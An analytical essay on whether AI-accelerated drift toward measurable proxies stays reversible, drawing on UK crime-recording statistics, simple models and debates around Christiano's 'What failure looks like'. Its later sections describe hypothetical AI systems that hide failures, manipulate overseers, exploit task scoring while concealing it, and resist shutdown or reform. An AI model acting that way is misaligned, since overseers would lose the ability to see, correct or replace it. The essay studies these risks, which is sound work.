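# Whether a slow drift toward measurable proxies would remain reversible

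## What drift toward proxies is, and what reversing it means

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an institution uses in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores to stand for learning, and hospitals use waiting times to stand for good care. Large organizations could hardly run without proxies, but a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. This is the now-common form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Proxy drift is the gradual version of this problem, in which effort and decisions shift toward the number and away from the goal.

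Artificial intelligence may enable institutions to optimize for their measures much harder. Some people expect the resulting drift to be an ordinary social problem, which societies will notice and repair as they have repaired others. Others fear that it could become permanent, because the same process may weaken people's understanding of what has gone wrong, the independent sources that would reveal it, and the power to intervene. The two sides often mean different things by "reversible", so this section first defines its terms using a familiar case.

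### Reported crime and actual crime

Governments want less crime, but nobody can count crime directly, so they count the crimes that the police record. An offense enters that count only if the victim reports it and the police write it down. In England and Wales, victims reported only about 36 percent of incidents, excluding fraud and computer misuse, in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). So the count can fall because crime falls, because victims stop coming forward, or because officers record less of what they hear.

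*Crime Recording* (2014), a national audit by the police inspectorate HMIC, found that forces failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offenses. Forces also cancelled crimes they had already recorded. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged 664 of them wrong, including over 200 in rape cases.

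It is harder to say how much of this was gaming, meaning that someone improved the score without advancing the goal. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports that, of 8,600 officers and staff surveyed who said they made recording decisions, 39 percent reported that performance and other pressures distorted those decisions. Several forces admitted that a culture of chasing targets had also distorted them. But the inspectors looked for hard evidence of manipulation and found relatively little. They put most of the blame on weak leadership and supervision, and on officers who did not know the rules. The case is not a clear example of Goodhart's law, because pressure and neglect both made the number a worse measure of its goal, and their effects are hard to tell apart from outside.

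England and Wales could check police records against the Crime Survey, which asks people about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. Changes in police recording therefore do not affect the survey. This makes it an independent measure, meaning a check on the goal that the people being judged have no stake in and cannot easily influence. The survey also asks victims whether they reported the crime. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains that statisticians can use the answers to estimate how many crimes reached the police, and then compare that estimate with the number the police recorded.

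The proxy and the independent measure can move in opposite directions for years. The Office for National Statistics reports that police-recorded violence rose steeply after 2015, mainly because recording improved, while the survey's estimate of violence fell by 36 percent over roughly the same decade. Anyone relying on the police figures alone would have concluded that violence was rising sharply. The UK government had warned that better recording might push the figures up, and had said it would welcome such a rise.

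### How a measure comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, several of which need no dishonesty at all.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a measure M equals G + e, where G is the goal and e is random error, choosing the highest values of M selects for both high G and high e. For example, a ministry might reward the police district with the largest fall in recorded crime. If real improvement and random error are normally distributed across districts with equal variance, a district that beats the average by 10 points on the measure will have beaten it by an expected 5 points in real improvement. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

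Extremal failure happens when pressure pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A modest fall in recorded burglaries may roughly match a real fall, but a figure near zero may mean that residents have given up calling the police. Causal failure happens when the person in charge changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher raises the grades in the register although no pupil has learned anything more.

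Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims, and it includes gaming. Campbell's law, which describes this kind of failure, holds that the more an indicator matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial. It is named after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India, when the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Good motives offer limited protection. Eckhouse uses a model of American policing to show how monitoring by numbers can lead even officials who care about the public interest to concentrate on work that does not serve it.

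### Why AI could widen the gap

The damage from any of these mechanisms grows with the effort put into raising the proxy. AI adds a great deal of that effort, but unevenly. In *What failure looks like*, the source of much of the pessimistic view, Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing reported crime with preventing crime. He argues that machine learning favors the easily measured goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Where no quick score exists, progress still depends on people understanding what they are doing and why it should work.

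In a comment under Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system told to lower the crime rate. It makes the crime report form longer, and reported crime falls. This is a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the form's length always affected the count but the authorities had never thought of it as something that would change. Hobson expected people to catch on quickly and to patch such a system many times before it found a method they would not notice. Christiano also expects patching to work for a while, but they disagree about how much optimizing power would build up behind the tricks that escape notice.

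The AI researcher Jason Wei describes this unevenness more precisely in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task suits training when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking an answer takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the result is a ranking rather than only a pass or fail. A tally of crime reports is quick to read and easy to rank, but judging whether a neighborhood has become safer, and whether the police made it so, meets hardly any of these conditions.

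Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the same concern by giving every task two costs. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on how long it takes to find out whether the result is right (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture investment) and on how much experience the human checker has, and neither of these improves just because computers do. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can affordably perform minus the share that humans can affordably verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen, but this result follows from their assumptions about how the two costs change, and they have not measured the gap in any real economy.

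Measurement can also improve. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by working on it beforehand, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that a computer-assisted classifier made data on knife crime more accurate and more consistent between forces. AI widens the gap only if it improves the pursuit of proxies faster than the checking of them.

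### What counts as a reversal

People who say that a drift "was reversed" may mean any of three things. The institution may have removed the stakes from the proxy, so that no one's budget, promotion or reputation depends on it. It may have replaced the proxy with a better one, which includes repairing the old one so thoroughly that it measures something different. Or it may have recovered the goal itself, such as the safety, learning or care that was lost while people focused on the proxy.

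These do not always happen together. A police force that drops its crime targets removes the stakes, but inspectors noted in 2014 that "changing ingrained instincts bred of a past regime takes time". Economists and physicists call it hysteresis when an effect persists after its cause is removed. A repaired proxy can also start to drift again under new pressure. After 2014 the inspectorate kept grading forces on how accurately they recorded crime, and several forces responded by recording too much. The statistics regulator found some working on the principle "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us" (HMICFRS is the inspectorate's later name). Improving the statistics also does not provide the investigation that a woman should have had in 2013, when the police wrongly cancelled her rape report.

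Any of the three can be slow, costly or impossible. A slow reversal happens through the ordinary working of institutions, though people may suffer in the meantime. A costly one is possible, but the people who would have to bear the cost may refuse. An impossible one can't be achieved with any amount of money, because the required knowledge, people or authority no longer exist. Catalini and colleagues draw a similar line for verification, between outputs that would cost humans more to check than the task is worth and outputs that humans couldn't check on any budget. "Lock-in" covers both the costly and the impossible cases, in which a bad state persists although a better one is available, because leaving it is too expensive or nobody is able to leave. The distinction still matters for what to do about it, because a subsidy, a law or a crisis can change how costly a reversal is but can't restore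 an ability that has disappeared.

### Four conditions for correction

Full recovery from a drift toward proxies requires four things. Someone has to recognize that the measure has failed. There has to be an independent measure, because otherwise the institution under suspicion can answer every complaint with its own good figures. Someone needs enough leverage to make the institution change course against the wishes of those who benefit from the drift. And the lost good has to be something that people can rebuild. If only this last condition is missing, a society can still remove the stakes or replace the proxy, but it will not get back what it lost.

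Crime recording in England and Wales partly met all four. The inspectorate documented the failure, and the Crime Survey and the inspectors' own audits supplied independent evidence. The statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation of the police figures in 2014, and the nine forces it later interviewed agreed that inspections had been instrumental in improving their standards. Training and supervision can also restore the skill of accurate recording, and Kent and Merseyside had improved rapidly once their leaders grasped the size of the problem. Nationally, recording accuracy rose from 80.5 percent in 2014 to 92.4 percent by the end of the 2021–22 inspections. The correction was real but slow, and the police figures still lack accreditation in 2026.

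The independent measure, the Crime Survey, also needs upkeep, because it depends on people's willingness to respond. The regulator suspended its accreditation in July 2022 over quality concerns and did not restore it until October 2024 (Humpherson, 2024, *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales*). Fewer than half of the households approached now respond (48 percent in the year to March 2026), although a review by the Office for National Statistics found that this had little effect on reliability.

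The four conditions provide a way to assess the historical cases below, which range from a bank's sales quotas to Soviet output plans. The relevant questions in each case are which conditions held, which failed, and which kind of reversal followed.

### A small model

Some arithmetic shows why the frequency and strength of correction matter so much. The model is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real institution. Let the gap between proxy and goal grow by d points a year. Every T years a correction comes and removes a share c of whatever gap has built up. If the gap just before a correction is G, the correction leaves (1 − c)G, and the next T years add dT. The gap stops growing from one round to the next when

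G = (1 − c)G + dT, which gives G = dT/c.

With d = 1, T = 5 and c = 0.5, the gap just before each correction settles at 10. If corrections come half as often and work half as well (T = 10, c = 0.25), it settles at 40. As c approaches zero, this gap grows without limit. Starting from no gap, the values just before each correction are as follows.

| | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 80 | Settles at |
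|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, c = 0.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| T = 10, c = 0.25 | 10 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 | 40 |
| No correction (c = 0) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | never |

In year 10 the three societies look nearly the same. Early experience of a drift is therefore weak evidence about where it will end.

Crime recording gives a rough idea of the size of c. The share of reported crime that went unrecorded fell from 19.5 to 7.6 percent in about eight years. If the whole episode is treated as a single correction, it removed around 60 percent of the gap. This happened under combined pressure from a statutory inspectorate, a national survey and a public scandal.

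The model is optimistic in assuming that a correction removes a fixed share of the gap, and so removes more when the gap is larger. Real reformers have limited staff and attention, so suppose that no correction can remove more than 6 points. With d = 1 and T = 5, drift adds 5 points a round and the gap still settles at 10. If d rises to 1.5, drift adds 7.5 points a round, and the gap eventually grows by 1.5 points every round instead of settling. Catalini and colleagues have a similar equation for AI systems, in which correction does not automatically grow with the gap. Alignment with human intent rises with human safety work and with whatever good behavior the systems absorb from human-made data, and falls in proportion to the measurability gap. If that gap keeps widening while human effort stays fixed, alignment eventually falls.

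In the basic model, faster drift alone does not make the drift permanent. Quadrupling the drift rate d raises the gap from 10 to 40, which is worse but still has a ceiling. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether T, the wait before anyone acts, and c, how much the action achieves, stay bounded. T depends mostly on recognition and independent measurement, and c mostly on leverage and the chance of rebuilding. Optimists expect scandals, rivals and inspectors to keep T short and c well above zero, even as AI speeds up the drift. Pessimists expect AI to lengthen T and push c toward zero.

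## The view that drift is an ordinary, recoverable cost

The strongest case for optimism about proxy drift has four premises, and it doesn't assume that measures work well or that the drift is harmless.

1. When a proxy comes apart from its goal, people get hurt, and they notice and complain.
2. Institutions deploy powerful optimizers in steps, so early failures are small and people learn from them before the stakes rise.
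3. Once people know about a failure, institutions patch the proxy or drop it, because keeping it costs them money, votes or legitimacy.
4. The tools that make a proxy easier to chase also make gaming easier to detect and the goal easier to measure.

If these premises hold, then in the small model above, T stays short and c stays well above zero even as AI speeds up the drift. Optimists can also point to corrections that followed public scandals, and to the possibility that people discount a score once they know others are gaming it.

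### Dantzig's diet

The simplest support for this view is historical. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong reply to Christiano's essay, Grue_Slinky tells a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems. He used it to plan his diet, gathering careful data and telling his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 computer's plan listed. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failed rounds, he settled for a common-sense diet.

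Grue_Slinky thinks people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it fails to solve the problem they care about, and stop using it there, rarely doing much harm in the process.

But Dantzig had unusually good conditions for correction. The error was obviously absurd, and the computer only made recommendations, so he could ignore its advice to drink vinegar. He had also set the objective himself and would have suffered from a bad plan. Someone whose benefit claim an automated system has wrongly rejected may not know why it failed, and can't switch the system off. Dantzig's patches also never worked. He recovered by dropping the proxy, which was easy because he and his wife already knew how to plan meals without a computer.

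At the end of the 2010s, Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence that Christiano's story had begun to come true, although machine learning was already widely used. Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view of the same period in a comment under Christiano's essay. He thought existing systems had already made the problem much worse, and that civilization had little ability left to pursue anything without a short-term feedback loop. Neither offered measurements, so their views do little to settle the question.

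### Failing in public before failing in secret

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson gave a more specific reason for optimism about systems that learn by trial and error and that people have checked carefully enough to trust with real jobs. Such a system can learn to avoid a behavior only by trying it and being penalized.

Suppose one of these systems controls a city's traffic lights to reduce jams. Hobson expected it to send drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. If nobody had taught it that crashes are bad, it would have to cause several that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only those that people would blame on someone else. By then the city would probably have shut it down or seriously modified it. Many such systems would be running at once, so the owners of some would learn from the failures of others. Hobson expected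 the result to be no more powerful or less aligned than modern capitalism.

His argument depends on how rare the undetectable tricks are. If one harmful trick in 50 would escape notice, and the system tried them at random, it would be caught 49 times on average before one succeeded, which would give people a lot of warning. But the number of warnings falls quickly if the system can predict what people will notice, because it no longer has to try tricks at random.

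Hobson limited his claim to learners only a little better than those of 2019, and more recent systems fit that description less well. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth cites research from 2025 on language models that exploit the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and hide that they are doing so. Hobson expected developers to learn from simulated failures, but a system that trains in simulation may also learn which failures bring a penalty, before the public has seen any of them.

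### Using AI to undo the damage

The researcher Carl Shulman, in another comment on Christiano's essay, doubted that a society could stay partly corrupted by its proxies for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly tries to do what they want, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook. People who had already lost the power to reverse such harms would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

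Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve the problem by default for a related reason. He thought Christiano's story assumed human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people might use AI to improve it. Christiano told Shulman that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay describes what he expects if they fail.

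A commenter writing as SoerenMind replied that a somewhat aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan is most plausible if people can check the system's solutions. But if they can, supervising AI was fairly easy to begin with, and there was less to worry about.

Shulman's argument only partly supports the optimists, because it counts against a long, slow decline but doesn't settle which of the two extremes a society will reach. It also assumes that the people who control the best AI want to reverse the drift, but a company that earns money from clicks has a reason to use the same tools to get more clicks.

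### When a partial objective does harm

These arguments are informal, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that shows why a fixed proxy is dangerous and how updating it can help. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy score.

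If this process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as one remains above its minimum, the system can improve the score by taking a little from it and using the freed resources to raise a counted attribute.

Their example is a service that recommends content. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the four squares can't exceed 100. The designers count only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero.

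| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the service starts out short of revenue and engagement. Past the point of greatest benefit, further optimization does harm, even though the score keeps rising.

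Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can exceed any limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either unreachable or undesirable, which they state precisely as the compactness of a certain set of states. The second is that at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss when the uncounted attributes can't fall very far. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the society started at (3, 3), but rises slightly from 4 if it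 started at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, although proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, avoids both problems. It requires that some uncounted attribute be above its minimum today, and that every reachable world in which that attribute is at its minimum be worse than today's. When both hold, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The society at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the one at (2, 2) doesn't.

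His critique helps the optimists in one respect, since it shows that the loss may be limited. The best reachable state in the example is worth about 6.6, so maximizing happiness alone forgoes about 2.4. A sensible society would accept that loss as ordinary if finding and pursuing true utility would use up more value than that. But Actual Balance is plausible for most things people care about, so serious harm doesn't require unusual assumptions. The theorems describe where optimization ends up in the long run, but not how long that takes. It might be next year or long after everyone has changed the system.

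### What updating requires of people

A society can change its proxies over time. In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. The human decides by comparing each attribute's "sensitivity", roughly the utility added by giving that attribute one more unit of resources. At the start of the recommender example, a unit of resources adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue as when it goes to well-being, so revenue belongs in the proxy. At the best point all four sensitivities are equal, and the human should switch the system off. If the system had gone past that point, the human could replace the proxy with one based on diversity and well-being.

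The human can take a series of small steps that each raise true utility by always counting the attributes that matter most at the moment. This result is the formal version of the claim that institutions fix bad proxies in time, but it holds only under demanding conditions.

- The human sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out, and knows which of them matter most now. Someone who watched only revenue and engagement quality would see the score climb from 2 to 14.1, with nothing to mark the turn at 10.
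- The system wastes nothing. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.
- The system moves slowly compared with the reviews. Its speed multiplied by the time between reviews must stay within the range where the current proxy works, so a system that becomes four times as fast needs reviews four times as often.
- The system does not hinder the human's attempts to change the proxy.

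Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger result for a system that can also hold every uncounted attribute constant. If the human always has it trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, the world approaches the best reachable state. They concede that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

Neth objects that this remedy requires a human who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and such a human would hardly need a proxy. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. He proposes a more modest rule, "chill optimization", in which people use the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, try to build a better one, and start again. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse. The rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the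 starting point, but it keeps them from optimizing a bad proxy indefinitely.

The rule describes ordinary public policy fairly well and is probably the best version of the optimists' position. But people can be wrong about whether things are getting better or worse. Anyone who judged violence in England and Wales by police records alone would have made this mistake. Neth adds that harm may appear only after a delay, that a natural disaster or a hostile actor may be the real cause of a decline, and that laws or institutions may keep a proxy in use after people notice it is failing.

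The model also makes recovery easier than it often is in reality, because the set of reachable states never shrinks and optimizing a new proxy can always restore what optimizing the old one depleted. A real community that has lost its well-being may not regain it when the recommendations improve. One concern in the paper's NeurIPS (2020) reviews was whether its results applied to real-world settings at all.

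### Backlash as a form of correction

The human in this model only adjusts an objective, while real people also strike, sue, vote and riot. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that two 2025 papers on AI risk, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave most of this out. The second describes gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Jedlička observes that both papers include only feedback loops that make matters worse. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked such opposition.

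Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose 2023 labor dispute produced demands for rules on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which he thinks may make them better at organizing. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. This would make drift easier to correct if people in one country could see that another had avoided the damage. Resistance may also come before a technological threshold is reached. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which merely expecting such a threshold provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI's development.

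All of this makes a smooth, unopposed slide less likely, but opposition does not guarantee correction. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also writes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades or permanently. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias in relying on that record, because AI that outthinks people could disrupt self-correction in new ways.

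Public anger also follows blame, even when the blame is misplaced. Jedlička notes that if a company lays off workers, the political reaction depends less on the real cause than on whom the public holds responsible. Backlash can therefore create pressure for change without helping anyone identify which proxy failed or what should replace it. Christiano expected this kind of pressure, with populist reform movements mostly missing their target and states that slow down falling behind their rivals economically and militarily.

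### What has to be true

In the small model, even weak corrections limit how large the gap can get, unless the drift grows beyond what reformers have the staff and attention to correct. Whether they can keep up depends on several empirical facts.

For drift to stay recoverable, someone outside the institution has to be able to tell whether the goal itself is getting closer or further away, even if they can't say by how much. Reviews have to speed up as the optimizers do. People who use AI to find and repair failures have to be able to check its work. Those harmed by the system need a way to reach someone with the authority to stop it, and that person needs a workable alternative, as Dantzig had when he gave up on the computer. Full recovery also requires that people can rebuild what they neglected in the meantime.

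Complaints, cautious deployment and patching have long track records, but these come from times when humans did the optimizing. The optimistic view also assumes that AI will improve correction as fast as it improves the pursuit of proxies. This assumption is untested, and the view depends on it more as AI systems become faster and harder to understand.

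## The view that drift could become permanent

Pessimists accept much of what optimists say about the early years. In Christiano's essay, people notice bad proxies and fix them, and the fixes work for a while. He worries about a later stage, when fixing the problems becomes too hard for people and they hand that work over to the same kind of system that needed fixing.

### How repair becomes another proxy

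In the first part of Christiano's story, companies, police forces and legislatures give AI systems measurable targets, and the numbers improve. Later, meeting the targets stops serving the goals behind them. Law enforcement, for example, lowers complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to use their growing profits to change the world, and their advisers eventually manipulate them into thinking they have.

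At first, people recognize these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, people can no longer work out which repairs would help, so they have to find them by trial and error. That requires a quick way to score repairs. Suppose a ministry runs 10,000 policing systems and uses AI to redesign any that its auditors criticize. If it keeps the redesigns that draw the fewest criticisms, it will select for systems that satisfy auditors, whether or not the streets are safer. The repair process is now optimizing for a proxy too, perhaps over a longer period than the original systems did. When people finally attempt large-scale reform, they meet opposition from what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

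Changing the small model shows how this affects correction (the numbers are again only illustrative). Suppose reviewers can see only a share v of each year's new drift. The visible gap still settles, at vdT/c, but the hidden gap grows by (1 − v)dT every round because nobody corrects it. With d = 1, T = 5, c = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the visible gap settles at 9, while the hidden gap grows by half a point a round and reaches 8 after 80 years. Now suppose reviewers keep penalizing visible failures until most remaining failures are hidden, and v falls to 0.5. The visible gap shrinks to 5, so the reviewers report progress, but the hidden gap grows five times as fast.

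The weakest step in Christiano's argument is the claim that people will have to rely on trial and error. In a comment under the essay, Tobias Baumann pointed out that humans also optimize for what is easy to measure, and argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not prefer easy measures. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with systems that try many things and do more of what works. His conclusion therefore depends on whether people build AI that helps them reason about repairs or AI that only searches for repairs that score well.

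### Why there may be no moment of recognition

Christiano thinks there may never be a time when most people agree that things have gone wrong, though many will vaguely sense it. He expects intellectual elites to disagree in good faith, because people really will be getting richer for a while and the loss of control will resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. They will also have reasonable arguments about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Economic statistics will not resolve the disagreement, because the systems optimize partly for the appearance of prosperity.

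Christiano expects that people can probably build systems that avoid overt harm, for instance by rewarding actions that lead to videos human raters find acceptable. He thinks those videos will still look fine when things have gone wrong. Seeing the problem would require understanding complicated facts that are beyond human comprehension, unlike in the case of the traffic lights that cause obvious crashes.

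In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything, and who owns a great deal on paper but can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable. He also gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. There may be no comparably efficient alternative, which would make opting out a hard coordination problem, and people may be unsure whether things are going well until it is too late to act. An owner can replace an employee who embezzles a little money, but a vast workforce of AI systems might seize the means people would need to replace it.

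The slow phase may also be short in calendar time. Christiano expects AI to speed up change so much that a period of drift in which a lot happens could look brief to an onlooker. This weakens the optimists' hope that people will learn from early failures, though if the drift is very slow, people may ignore the warnings.

### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Christiano's essay does not fully explain why society couldn't recover once it understood the problem. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) proposes five mechanisms that might prevent recovery.

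| Mechanism | How it hinders repair | Clarke's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the proxy alone falls behind | US police departments keep using cheap predictive algorithms that he describes as racially biased, because this helps them meet their crime targets |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the proxy block rules against it | Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government as regulators sought new rules in 2019 |
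| Genuine ambiguity | The gains appear in clear measures, while the harm does not | People disagree about whether capitalism is good in the long run |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society can't function without the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them | A society that learned electricity would harm its distant future would probably keep using it |
| Opposition | The systems mislead people about the problem or resist changes | Recommendation algorithms may make users' views more extreme because extreme users are more predictable |

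Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity mostly delay repair. A police chief who drops the algorithm may lose the job if reported crime rises, but a law that binds every department would remove that penalty. A later government can undo regulatory capture, and an independent measure can reduce ambiguity. In the small model, these mechanisms lengthen T and lower c, and they could last a long time, but none of them reduces c to zero.

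The policing example also shows that some drift may be worth accepting. Rohin Shah doubted that people would, on reflection, prefer to have only human bias if it meant higher crime and higher costs. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the algorithm might entrench it, or set a precedent for using more capable systems in the same way. A reasonable decision today could therefore make the drift harder to reverse later.

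Clarke gives two accounts of dependency. In his summary, it helps explain permanent lock-in, but in discussing opposition he treats it as a source of delay and cost that society might still overcome through retraining. The second account is more convincing in most cases. If hospitals replaced their doctors with AI and the medical schools closed, returning to human medicine would be slow and dangerous, but people could reopen the schools as long as the knowledge survived and someone could teach it.

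Needing AI is also different from needing a particular proxy. A country that can't give up electricity can still change how it generates power. Similarly, a country that can't run its hospitals without AI might still replace the measure that the AI pursues. Dependency prevents that kind of reversal only if people also lose the ability to judge which measure would be better, or the leverage to impose it.

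Opposition is the barrier most likely to be permanent, because it can defeat each later attempt at repair. A system that maximizes people's reported sense of security would score worse if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. Clarke thinks the danger depends heavily on how general the systems are. An AI police service that only minimizes complaints received by the end of the day wouldn't run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide reformers' attention, undermine their leaders, or cut funding for research on better objectives. Shah also thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

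### Three historical precedents

Climate change is one of three historical cases Clarke uses to test his mechanisms. In his account, electricity companies gained by burning fossil fuels, oil companies lobbied against European climate laws, and scientists did not reach a consensus on human causes until the 1990s. The resulting delays allowed some irreversible damage. But Clarke notes that this damage is irreversible because the climate physically changed, whereas his theory of AI relies on dependency and opposition. The case therefore supports the more limited conclusion that delay alone can cause a permanent loss if people can't rebuild what the drift destroys.

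The agricultural revolution is a better precedent for lock-in without an organized opponent. Farming communities could support larger populations than hunter-gatherers, and their numbers gave them military power. Clarke suggests that farming made life worse on average for thousands of years because it brought epidemics, physical stress and poorer diets, though he acknowledges some controversy over the skeletal evidence. A farming community couldn't easily go back to foraging, since foraging would not have fed its larger population and its members had probably lost some of the necessary skills. Even if it had gone back, it would have faced stronger farming neighbors.

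Competition and dependency can thus sustain a bad arrangement for thousands of years, even though nobody planned it. But no institution had adopted population size as a measure of well-being, so this was not a case of Goodhart's law. And an arrangement can last that long without being permanent.

Clarke's third case is the colonization of New Zealand. The Māori were its only people in 1769, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over its future. Each tribe had good reasons to trade land for guns and metal tools, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. The trade made the Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, but the tribes lost collectively. Clarke reports that in 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British also broke agreements,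 confiscated land and went to war.

Shah found this case quite similar to how he would expect an AI failure to happen. The early stages are a good comparison, since each participant gained from a bargain that weakened them all. But the lasting loss came from an opponent with its own aims and an army, so the case is better evidence that opposition can make a loss permanent than that drift can.

Clarke chose three precedents in which his mechanisms had operated, so they can show that lasting losses happen, but not how often societies in similar positions recover. He calls this kind of historical reasoning "far from decisive evidence" and suggests that later researchers look for cases in which the mechanisms did not operate.

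### Permanence without AI that seeks power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system tries to take it from them. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also serve people because they need people's help to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter even more.

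The economy is the clearest example offered for this view. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Companies pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to pay people. People then have less money to spend, and so less influence over what companies make. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

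Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that severely harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities failed, which limited the damage. AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep harmful ones in circulation even if no people believed them. In each case, an institution can keep pursuing a measure of success, such as economic growth, after it has stopped benefiting people.

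States regulate companies and public opinion influences states, so these institutions might correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For example, tobacco companies used their profits to influence government policy and cultural attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could use their profits to win friendlier laws, earn more under those laws, and then buy more influence.

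Well-meant fixes can also shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation leaves most people without wages, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can pay their bills again, but they now rely on the government's payments, while it no longer relies on their taxes. This shifts economic leverage from the people to the state. Similarly, asking the government to protect people from manipulative AI-made culture would give it more power over how they understand the world.

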